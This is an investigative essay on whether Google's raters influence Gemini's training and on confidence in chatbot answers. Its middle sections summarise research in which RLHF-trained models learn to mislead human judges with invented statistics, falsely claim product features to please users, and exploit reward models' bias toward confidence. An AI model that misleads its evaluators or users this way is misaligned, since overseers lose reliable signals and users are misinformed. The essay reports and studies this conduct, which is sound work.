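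Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes a similar step at the end of development, in which executives assess evaluation results before deciding whether to launch a product. This shows that Google acts on its measurements. But the evaluations mainly concern safety, privacy and security, so they aren't evidence that a preference for confident answers has ever decided a launch.

### If only the aggregate matters

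Google told Engadget that ratings are a helpful data point "when taken in aggregate". If this means that no single rating has a noticeable effect, it is nearly always true. If 580 of 1,000 raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one, the formula for turning choices into rewards gives the confident answer a reward that is higher by ln(580/420), or 0.323. If one of those 580 raters switches to the cautious answer, the difference falls to 0.319.

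But the time limits and the ban on skipping applied to many raters, and a bias they share doesn't cancel out when Google adds up their ratings. With 1,000 comparisons, chance typically moves the result by only about 1.6 percentage points, so an engineer could easily distinguish a 58% preference from an even split, and a reward model could easily learn it.

A single rating can also matter when Google collects only a few. To teach the developers' version of Gemini other languages, Google translated English training examples by machine and had at least three people rate each translation. It kept an example only if most raters found the translation accurate. With three raters, one person's vote decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree. If each rater independently approves 80% of translations, that happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time.

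Those votes decided which examples Gemini would learn from, which is about as direct as a rating's influence can be. They were not used to train a reward model or measure a finished chatbot. Judging translations is a different job from judging medical advice, and there is no sign that GlobalLogic's or Appen's raters judged translations. But the votes make it hard to defend a blanket claim that ratings do not directly shape Google's models.

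### If ratings train a reward model

The remaining interpretation is that ratings train a reward model, which in turn trains Gemini, and that Google calls this influence indirect. Google's publications support this interpretation the most.

Before Bard existed, Google fine-tuned its chatbot model LaMDA on human feedback, according to *Google Bard*, a reference page on the site LifeArchitect. The LaMDA paper doesn't use that term. By September 2023 Bard had moved from LaMDA to a newer model, PaLM 2, so LaMDA's training doesn't show what Google did with the ratings that Alba wrote about that July.

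When Google launched Bard, it also published an overview by James Manyika, its head of technology and society, according to Search Engine Journal. A later version, *An overview of the Gemini app* by Manyika and Hsiao, dates from July 2024, five months before Google's statement to Engadget. In it, they confirm that Gemini learns from a reward model trained on people's comparisons. They liken this process to rewarding a child for a job well done.

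A shorter passage in the overview is harder to reconcile with Google's statement. Manyika and Hsiao write that evaluators assess the quality of Gemini's answers and suggest improvements, and that this feedback "becomes part of the Gemini learning process". They then refer the reader back to their account of fine-tuning and reward models, so evaluators very likely do more than measure quality. Google still had the same text on its website in August 2026, after all three statements.

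The overview also mentions a step after training. Gemini drafts several answers to a prompt, removes any that fail a safety check, ranks the rest by quality and shows the user the best. Manyika and Hsiao don't explain what does the ranking. If it is a model trained on ratings, raters' preferences affect which answer the user sees, even if they never changed Gemini itself. Google's 2023 denial was specifically about the output of its models.

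Google is more direct in its public code of behavior for Gemini, where it says it depends on "a global network of raters to help train and test Gemini".

The technical report on the first Gemini models adds that Google trained its reward models on raters' preferences about creativity, safety, factuality and other qualities. Google used automatic raters to guide development and to monitor the chatbot once people were using it.

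*Gemini 2.5* describes a more complicated arrangement in its section on safety training. The reward combines scores from a "Data Reward Model", trained on people's comparisons, with those from a "Critic", an AI model that grades answers against a written list of criteria without requiring ratings of its own.

The balance between the two could matter a lot. Suppose the Data Reward Model scores a confident wrong answer 0.3 higher than a cautious correct one, because raters slightly preferred it. The Critic has instructions to check the facts and scores the correct answer 1 point higher. If w is the weight on the human part, the wrong answer comes out ahead only when

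0.3w > 1 − w

or when w is more than about 0.77. A good Critic could thus cancel a bias among raters even if their comparisons supplied most of the reward. A Critic that was itself fooled by a confident tone would make matters worse. Google hasn't published the weights, or the criteria it uses for this purpose.

Google's model cards are shorter and add little. Google DeepMind's 2025 card, *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, lists human preference data among the training material, as do the Gemini 3 Pro card (Google DeepMind) and summary (Google, 2026).

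Automatic raters now do some of the measuring. The safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come from automated evaluations. In the *Responsible AI Progress Report*, Google credits Gemini 2.0's reasoning with "major advances" both in automating evaluations and in developing training data to deal with risks. People still evaluate models too, and the Gemini 3 Pro card mentions that both people and automatic systems test a model throughout its training. But if machines can do more of the measuring, measurement alone is a weaker explanation of why Google still needs so many people to compare answers.

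### The missing link to GlobalLogic and Appen

Google's best defense is that none of these documents names the raters' employers. Google trains Gemini on human preferences, but they might not be those of the people who complained.

The first Gemini report refers to "human raters" and to data from vendors. Manyika and Hsiao mention "evaluators", and say that "experts" usually write or review the example answers. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists data from Google's users and from its own workforce. Google could in principle get the comparisons it trains on from users, employees and a few specialist firms, and use GlobalLogic's ratings only for evaluation. GlobalLogic advertises reinforcement learning and fine-tuning services, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the advertisement doesn't name Google as the customer.

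Stanford University researchers asked Google about this more or less directly when they requested the five largest sources of new data that people had made for building the model. The request appears in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Google declined to name any sources "for safety and security reasons", arguing that details about training data could help someone "reconstruct, infer or manipulate" it. The researchers also asked what instructions Google gives the people who make the data. Google replied that it follows industry guidelines, one of which is to give workers verified instructions, but it didn't publish the instructions. Google scored zero on both questions and on a third about pay, location and labor protections.

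The security argument has some merit, because a person who knew which firm supplied the comparisons could get a job there and choose bad answers on purpose. But newspapers had already reported that GlobalLogic's raters work on Gemini. Google could tell the public a good deal by confirming whether the raters' choices train a reward model, while adding little to what a saboteur could already learn.

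Google declined to answer several other questions about training data in the same index, including some unrelated to raters, so its silence here isn't an admission.

### Which tasks the statement fits

The statement is easiest to believe about blind tests of finished models. When raters compare a new Gemini with an old one, their ratings can help Google decide which is better without entering the training data. The comparisons with Claude were probably of this kind. Google DeepMind said that it doesn't train Gemini on Anthropic's models, and rewarding Gemini for resembling Claude's winning answers would come close to doing so.

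Google's statement hardly applies to raters who rewrite answers, because Gemini can learn their wording directly, without a reward model. Google told employees in 2023 that Bard "learns best by example". A rewrite isn't strictly a rating, so the statement may be literally true but misleading about what people with the job title "rater" contribute.

Most of the work that raters complained about lies between these cases. They picked the better of two answers, or scored one answer for helpfulness, and didn't know what happened to their ratings afterward. Google needs judgments like these to train reward models, so someone must supply them. Training is the more likely use of the 2023 Bard raters' work, given Google's own remark about improving the models. The evidence is less direct for GlobalLogic's raters. Google told Engadget that raters "perform a wide range of tasks across many different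 Google products", which is a good reason to doubt that any one claim holds for all of their ratings.

Whether the statement is true depends on what Google means by "directly." If it means that no rating goes straight into the text a user sees, that is true of nearly all ratings, but nobody had suggested otherwise. If it means that hurried or unqualified ratings can't affect how Gemini writes, Google's own account of how it trains Gemini gives good reason to doubt it.

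### What would settle it

Google could resolve most of this in a paragraph stating, for each supplier and kind of task, whether the ratings trained a reward model or an automatic rater, supplied examples for fine-tuning, decided which examples to keep, or only measured finished models. It may already have the records, since it wrote in the *Responsible AI Progress Report* that it was investing in systems to track "the origins and transformations of data" in its AI. If Google could say that no rating from GlobalLogic had entered the training of Gemini, its reward models or its automatic raters, then those ratings could have influenced Gemini only through evaluation.

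If Google did use some ratings in training, it would help to know how many, on which subjects, and what Google did with ratings from people who had noted that they didn't know the subject. Ten thousand comparisons of medical answers would matter more here than a million comparisons of birthday poems.

An experiment would be better still. Google could train two copies of a small model, one with a particular supplier's ratings and one without, and have qualified people check how accurate and how confident each copy's answers are. It used much the same method to test whether image data would harm Gemini's text. An outside auditor could oversee the test without publishing any training data. If the two copies hedged equally well, that supplier's ratings would be an unlikely source of any overconfidence in Gemini, whether Google had used them directly or indirectly.

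## Experiments on whether hurried or unqualified raters reward confident answers

The earlier example of how the skipping rule could reverse a reward assumed that 70% of unqualified raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one. Nobody has published such a figure for Google's raters, but since 2023 researchers have run several experiments on how other people judge confident, uncertain and false answers.

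Raters could make random mistakes, favour confident wording or favour safe disclaimers. The experiments give fairly good evidence that raters mark down expressed doubt, which has much the same result as favouring confidence. They also show that raters make a great many mistakes. Hardly any of the experiments test disclaimers.

### How an assertive tone hides errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether people overlook factual errors in answers that sound sure. The researchers had five chatbots summarize news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. Hidden instructions told the chatbots to write some answers in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" and others "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers recruited through the site Prolific then looked for errors, with instructions to check facts on Google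 or Wikipedia. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves.

The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of these three groups, the authoritative answers had the most errors by the researchers' count, but the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The crowdworkers found errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate in authoritative answers, and at more than half of it in cautious ones. Purely random mistakes by the crowdworkers wouldn't depend on tone like this.

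The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind. They could also see each answer's tone, so the same bias may have affected their own judgments.

Hosking and colleagues mention no time limit, but their crowdworkers earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers. According to Stackhouse, Bard's raters often had two or three minutes for a task.

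Other crowdworkers scored the answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Assertiveness and quality were strongly correlated (0.68), and the answers written under the cautious instruction got the lowest scores. But that instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the crowdworkers had good reason to mark refusals down. Good answers may also strike people as more assertive, so the correlation doesn't prove that the crowdworkers rewarded tone.

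### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with reinforcement learning and asked people to judge the models' answers before and after training.

In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They saw the passage and the model's argument for one of the answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Most of the 35 were teachers, writers, editors or students. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

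These people had reason to try hard. On the reading task, they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Wen and colleagues had also dropped ten of the 45 people they first hired for that task, including some who blindly agreed with the model.

They trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward model built on the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The other used a reward model built on the judgments of people who had no time limit. They rewarded the programming model for passing two easy tests. In the table, approval is the share of the model's answers that people judged correct.

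| Source of the rewards | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Verdicts without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Two easy program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, although people approved of more of them. In one case, people did worse than chance.

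An engineer who relied on these people to compare the old and new versions would have concluded that training had improved the model.

The 70% in the first row happens to match the figure in the skipping example, but the situations differ because people here saw an argument only for the wrong answer. They might have chosen better if they had also seen a good argument for the correct one.

People were short of time when they judged the finished models, but the ratings behind the second row came from people who could take as long as they liked, so the experiment doesn't show that hurried ratings taught the models to mislead. Giving Google's raters more time might therefore reduce the problem without removing it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for being correct, it misled people far less, so the accuracy of the reward mattered.

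Confident wording was only part of what fooled people. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. One person accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had invented the statistics. Google's 2023 guidelines gave credit for specific answers and required only a quick web search, so raters following them might also have rewarded a made-up statistic.

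Wen and colleagues didn't compare three minutes with thirty, or skilled people with unskilled ones. Their results show how often capable people in a hurry can be wrong, but not how many of those errors the hurry caused.

### Raters' dislike of expressed doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a preference for certainty in four collections of comparisons, including ones published by OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted phrases that strengthen a claim, such as "I'm certain", and phrases that weaken one, such as "maybe".

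Raters did not prefer the strengthened answers, contrary to what the researchers expected. Strengthening phrases appeared in 2.72% of the chosen answers and 2.95% of the rejected ones, and weakening phrases appeared in 4.47% and 5.02%. When one answer had a weakening phrase and the other had neither kind, raters chose the weakened answer 9% less often.

So raters slightly preferred answers that left out doubt, but they didn't reward added claims of certainty. That preference may be enough to make a chatbot sound confident. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions and the opening words of an AI's reply. People relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the reply began with a plain phrase like "The answer is", about as often as when it began with "I'm certain". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

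A gap of 9% means a split of roughly 55 to 45, which is too small to reverse the reward in the skipping example. But the gap is an average over many kinds of questions, including easy ones, and raters may rely more on tone when they can't judge the content. Raters may also be partly right to reject hedged answers, which may be wrong more often because people and models tend to hedge when they don't know. Counting phrases is not enough to tell whether raters disliked the hedging or the quality of the answers.

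Some newer results suggest that people can make good use of hedges. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to accept an AI's contributions to a shared task. When the researchers hedged only the wrong contributions, people accepted 34% of them instead of 59%. Acceptance of correct contributions barely changed, from 79% to 74%.

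Hedging worked less well when the AI placed its own hedges, about 69% of which fell on real errors. People accepted 49% of the correct contributions that it hedged by mistake, compared with 87% of the same contributions without a hedge. The overall differences in this part of the experiment were not statistically significant, but they suggest why hedging is hard to train. A rater who knows the right answer will see that a hedge on it is unnecessary, while one who doesn't know can't tell a useful hedge from a useless one.

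The effect of a warning also depends on its form. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered questions with an AI's help and rated their confidence in their own final answers from 1 to 5. A warning about the AI's whole answer lowered their average confidence from 4.25 to 4.09. Marking the uncertainty of individual words didn't lower it significantly, and led people to agree with the AI more often.

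Experts may be more tolerant of answers that admit what they don't cover. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that most of the specialists who assessed answers about research papers preferred an admission of limits to an unreliable attempt. One said that a good answer would be "I don't have enough information to answer that question." These are stated preferences, and someone who praises honesty in an interview may still pick the fuller answer when comparing two. But specialists are at least more likely to notice if the fuller answer is wrong.

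### Reward models that favor stated confidence

A small preference among raters can become a large one in a reward model. Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model, trained on the same four collections, short replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies, with no phrase expressing certainty or doubt, scored 4.03 on average, strengthened replies 0.82 and weakened replies −1.86. Under the usual formula for converting scores into preferences, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened replies corresponds to a 99.7% chance that people would choose the plain one. In the training data, the split had been close to even. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a "maybe" makes up much more of a short reply about a capital city than of a long answer. But a chatbot that often gives short factual replies would learn to leave it out.

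In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of stated confidence by attaching a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low score (0 to 3) to an identical copy. Reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when people had rejected the answer. Language models trained with reinforcement learning also mostly rated their own confidence near the top of the scale, while earlier versions of the same models used a wider range of scores.

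Higher stated confidence doesn't always mean worse calibration. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, but their results for Meta's Llama 3 are mixed. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy shrank in nine of twelve tests, probably because training also made the model more accurate in most of those tests, so some of the extra confidence was justified.

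They also tried two remedies that need no new ratings. One gives the reward model extra practice in preferring high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other changes the reward during training. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, scores what is left, and then calculates:

new reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the stated confidence, and the average is a running average of recent scores. If an answer scores 1 point above average with a stated confidence of 90%, the bonus is 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8. If it scores 1 point below average at the same confidence, the model loses 0.8. On one set of common-sense questions, this cut Llama 3's calibration error from 17 percentage points to 5, with no loss of accuracy.

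But the formula corrects only the reward model's bias toward stated confidence, and it still depends on that model to score answers accurately. If training on unqualified raters' judgments has led the reward model to overrate a wrong answer about ibuprofen, the formula gives the chatbot a higher reward for saying it is 90% sure of that answer.

More recent work found the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them among the best publicly available. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. An ideal reward model with knowledge of the subject would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one. All five scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy in picking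 it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues removed much of this bias without retraining the reward models. They averaged a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while reading) for hedged answers and for plain ones. They used the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging, and subtracted it from the activity before the model calculated a reward. The reward models then tended to prefer plain answers on questions they got right and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Their average score on a general test stayed at 70.1%. A company that knew its raters disliked hedged answers could correct for this fairly easily, and Google may already do something similar.

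The source of the bias is less clear. Three of the five reward models belong to the Skywork family, whose developers used both people and AI to label comparisons. Some of the bias may have come from the AI labels or from the text used to train the underlying language models, rather than from hurried raters.

### More time and more knowledge

Some recent studies measure how long raters took or how much they knew. Their results are more mixed than the complaints of Google's raters suggest.

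Crowdworkers can make many errors even after passing a qualifying test. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a check of 108 places where such crowdworkers had marked an error in a computer-written text. The researchers judged only 45.3% of those marks correct. This result doesn't show that the crowdworkers favoured any style.

Fast raters aren't always worse. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of short stories, with median times per pair ranging from 108 to 418 seconds. Leaving out a fast rater changed the overall result about as much as leaving out one of several much slower ones. But judging a story is mostly a matter of taste and takes no research, unlike checking a medical answer.

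In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who spent longer in total reviewing an AI's suggestions "corrected" more suggestions that had been right. Reviewers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three suggestions and 48 seconds on each of the rest. Perhaps the extra time led the slower reviewers to see errors that weren't there, or perhaps unsure people were both slower and more suspicious. If slow raters are also more suspicious of chatbots' answers, longer time limits would make them stricter with confident claims, including some true ones.

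*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares an AI judge's assessments of long research answers with those of people who knew the general area and people who knew the exact topic. Overall, the AI judge agreed more with the people who knew only the general area. The specialists seem to have had more specific expectations about how thoroughly sources should support a claim. Companies that replace human raters with automatic ones may therefore get judgments more like a generalist's than a specialist's.

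None of these studies gave similar people different time limits for the same answers to see whether those with less time chose confident errors more often. That experiment would be the most direct test of the raters' complaint, and it would be easy to run with a few hundred medical questions.

### Disclaimers

There is much less evidence about safe disclaimers. The closest result, from Hosking and colleagues, is that refusals lowered the overall quality score more than any other kind of error, including factual errors. People who dislike refusals that much probably don't reward caution for its own sake, but they might not mind a disclaimer at the end of a full answer, since it barely inconveniences the reader.

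An example from the same work shows that a model can sound confident and still add disclaimers. When Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, was asked for a sloe gin recipe, it warned that making the drink might be illegal and that some recipes contain toxic ingredients. When instructed to be authoritative, it described itself as knowledgeable and began the recipe, but still advised the user to consult a medical professional before drinking any alcohol. Llama 2 had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the researchers had also given it a standing instruction to be safe. The disclaimer may have come from that instruction or from Meta's safety training rather than from raters' preferences.

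Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found that using reinforcement learning to train small Llama models to satisfy users can increase both unsupported claims and vague wording. The models acted as shopping assistants. When a Llama 3 model had no information about a feature the user wanted, it claimed the product had that feature 20.9% of the time before this training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The models' internal estimates of what was true changed less than their claims did.

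On the same shopping task, unverified claims rose by 55.6% and "weasel words" by 26.8%. Weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "many experts say" or "may help in some cases". They are a different kind of hedge from "consult a doctor", and a salesperson has different reasons to use them. An AI model did the labeling, and people who labeled some of the same material often disagreed with one another, so the exact increases are uncertain. The experiment also tested the goal of satisfying the user immediately, not the speed or skill of raters. It does show that training on approval can produce a style that is both confident and hedged.

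A reward that punishes false claims can also encourage hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training a model to write image captions, with an AI judge comparing the claims in them. A caption that hedges everything gives the judge little to mark as false, so the researchers added a penalty for systematic hedging. They allow some uncertain phrases, and more in longer captions, then multiply the reward by about 0.9 for each one beyond the allowance, so a caption with five too many keeps 61% of its reward. A rater who strictly marked down every claim they couldn't confirm might likewise push a chatbot towards vagueness.

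The effect of disclaimers is harder to predict because they also make answers longer. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers up to a point, which would favor an extra paragraph of caution. But Fein and colleagues found that several of the newer reward models penalize wordiness, because their developers overcorrected for the older preference for long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that models can write longer answers when they are unsure, because they qualify and elaborate more. A penalty on length could therefore remove useful hedges along with empty disclaimers.

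None of these experiments compared the same medical answer with and without "consult a doctor", so the claim that hurried raters reward disclaimers is still a guess.

### Why none of this was tested on Google's raters

Researchers outside Google can't easily recreate the conditions its raters described. The public has seen only parts of the rating guidelines, and Google hasn't released its ratings or the reward models it trained on them. Outside researchers have had to hire their own raters and train open models, mostly from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

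Some of this work includes Google's models but doesn't answer the question. Liang and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash as Google had released it, without training it further. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Mechanical Turk workers scored how confident hedged sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written some of those sentences. The workers didn't choose between answers, so their scores don't show whether they would have rewarded the hedges.

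Google's raters could be better or worse than the people in these experiments. Stackhouse had ten years of practice, far more than most crowdworkers, and Google gave raters guidelines on what to look for, which can help. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had first checked answers for particular errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely.

However, the people who judged answers for Wen and colleagues could earn twice as much for a correct verdict, whereas Bard's raters risked being locked out if they were slow, and some of GlobalLogic's heard that they might lose their jobs. Most people in the experiments also had the relevant skills, or at least a passage or a search engine to consult. GlobalLogic didn't let raters skip tasks, so people were given cardiology questions that they had no training to judge. No published experiment has tested raters who lack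 the relevant training and have only five minutes to judge an answer.

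## How confident and hedged Gemini's answers are, and what else could explain it

Gemini's answers may be confident, hedged or both, depending on the version. In November 2025, when Google's best model couldn't answer a question correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of saying it didn't know. By the end of September 2026, its successor did this less often than any other leading model. If raters' working conditions explain the earlier behavior, something must also explain the change, and several other causes could account for both.

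### How often Gemini guesses

These results come from AA-Omniscience, a test that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025 (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions in six fields, including health and law. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and they are meant to be so hard that only an expert could answer them. Models can't search the web during the test, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

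One question asks for the heating value of a kind of coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect. If a model answers that it would need to check a table to be certain, the question counts as not attempted.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as:

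incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

A rate of 88% means that, of the questions the model didn't get right, it answered 88% wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 12%. It doesn't mean that 88% of all the model's answers are wrong.

Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in November 2025, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Flash reached 91% the next month (TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*). The rate was 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 64% for xAI's Grok 4, and 26% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. Gemini was one of the chatbots most likely to guess, though GPT-5 wasn't far behind. Only three of the first 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

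Gemini 4 behaves very differently. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, reports a rate of 15% for Argon, against 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Argon got 50% of the questions right, five percentage points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, perhaps because it declined to answer some questions that the older model would have guessed correctly.

In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Argon's rate is 4%, down from 15%. The change of questions may explain the drop, so it isn't evidence that Argon became more careful. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score, with 79% of answers right and about 12% wrong. But it gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. A year earlier, Anthropic's models were the cautious ones.

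The reasoning setting matters too. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, came first on AA-Omniscience when it launched on 28 October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It was tested at its high setting, which makes it reason at greater length before answering. Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, gave Carbon's hallucination rate as 11%, up from Argon's 4%. But on the current leaderboard, Carbon's rate at the medium setting is also 4%. If these figures come from the same test, extra reasoning nearly tripled the rate. Ratings are unlikely to explain that difference, since both settings presumably use the same trained model.

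Descriptions of Gemini's style also go out of date quickly. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Good test results may not carry over to everyday use. Schoon (2026) reported in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* that some people found the new model disappointing in practice, though Google defended it.

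### How often a firm answer is right

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right. Readers also want to know how likely an answer is to be correct, which is closer to what calibration measures.

In the published figures, Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of the questions right. It answered 88% of the other 47% wrongly, or about 41% of all the questions. So when it gave an answer that was either right or wrong, it was right an estimated 53 / (53 + 41) = 56% of the time.

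The table gives the same estimate for other models, using the test as it was before October 2026. The last two columns and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and date of results | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Right, when right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 53% | 88% | 41% | 56% |
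| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 49% | 31% | 54% |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19% | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8% | 87% |

Of the five models from 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the worst hallucination rate, but its answers were the most likely to be right because it had more factual knowledge. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined far more often and was still wrong more often than right when it answered. The Decoder treats a high hallucination rate as a sign of overconfidence, which is fair for questions a model can't answer. But a reader who saw only unhedged answers would have had slightly more reason to trust Gemini's than GPT-5's. Both models were badly overconfident, because they were told to answer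 only when sure and were wrong about half the time.

The questions are much harder than most of what people ask, so these percentages don't describe everyday accuracy. The test also doesn't measure how sure an answer sounds. "It's probably 28.0" and "28.0" would both count as incorrect. A model could lower its hallucination rate by giving vaguer answers such as "25", which count as partially correct, without ever answering "I don't know".

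The grader is a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could bias the grades in Google's favor. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades matched people's better than those of the other models they tried. It mostly compares a short answer with a reference, which leaves little room for bias, and it still gave Google's models poor marks in 2025.

### Sources in answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news when they could search the web. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of all answers and in 76% of Gemini's.

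Sourcing problems accounted for most of that gap. The journalists found serious ones in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of each rival's. The problems included claims without a source and claims that the source didn't support.

A true statement with a missing link counts as a sourcing problem, so the finding doesn't show that three-quarters of Gemini's answers were false. But a bad citation can make an answer seem more certain than it is, even if its wording is modest. If Gemini credits a broadcaster with something the broadcaster never reported, the reader gets a false reason to believe the claim.

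Hurried raters could have contributed to Gemini's sourcing problems. Opening a link and reading the page takes time, and a rater who skips that step may reward an answer just for having citations. But rushed rating is common across the industry, and Gemini's sourcing problems were much worse than its rivals'. The cause may have been something more specific to Google, such as how its app found and attached links. The answers date from May and June 2025, well before Gemini 4, so they don't show how good its sourcing is now.

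### Caveats, disclaimers and neutrality

*Measuring Personality Drift Across LLM Model Versions*, an informal online comparison, gives more direct evidence of how Gemini words its answers than tests of knowledge and sourcing do. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.5 points lower for directness than Claude Opus 4.6, the comparison's baseline, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.3 points lower. Both tended to open with context and caveats, while Claude gave the answer first. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not differ significantly from Claude.

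This is weak evidence, because context isn't the same as doubt, and a model might score low just because it is slow to get to the point. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a hallucination rate of 88%. It apparently led with caveats but still guessed when it should have declined to answer, which is close to the style this inquiry set out to test.

Medical and legal disclaimers are a separate matter. AA-Omniscience has questions on health and law, but a wrong dose is still wrong if the model adds "consult a doctor". According to The Decoder, Google's models before Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do worst among the major commercial models in all six fields. A warning on their medical answers would have been justified, but a general disclaimer would look the same whether a model was right 56% or 87% of the time.

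Gemini doesn't stand out on opinions in the informal comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 volunteered opinions less often than Claude, by 0.8 points, and hedged more, by 0.6 points, but neither difference was significant. The comparison covered opinions in general, so it is weak evidence about elections, where Google's public code for the Gemini app requires neutrality.

The three kinds of hedge have different histories. Gemini's opening caveats seem to have faded between versions 2.5 and 3.1, and by version 4 it admitted ignorance much more often. Its neutrality on politics is a policy Google had published by July 2024. Poor rating conditions are therefore unlikely to explain all three.

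### Exams that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that chatbots guess for much the same reason students do. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it.

The incentive to guess disappears if the penalty for wrong answers is large enough, much as guessing a date stops improving ratings when raters catch enough mistakes. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining earns 0, a guess raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is greater than k / (1 + k). AA-Omniscience's main score takes off one point for each wrong answer, so the threshold is 50%. Raising it to 90% would take a penalty of 9 points. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models the penalty in advance so that they can apply the right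 threshold.

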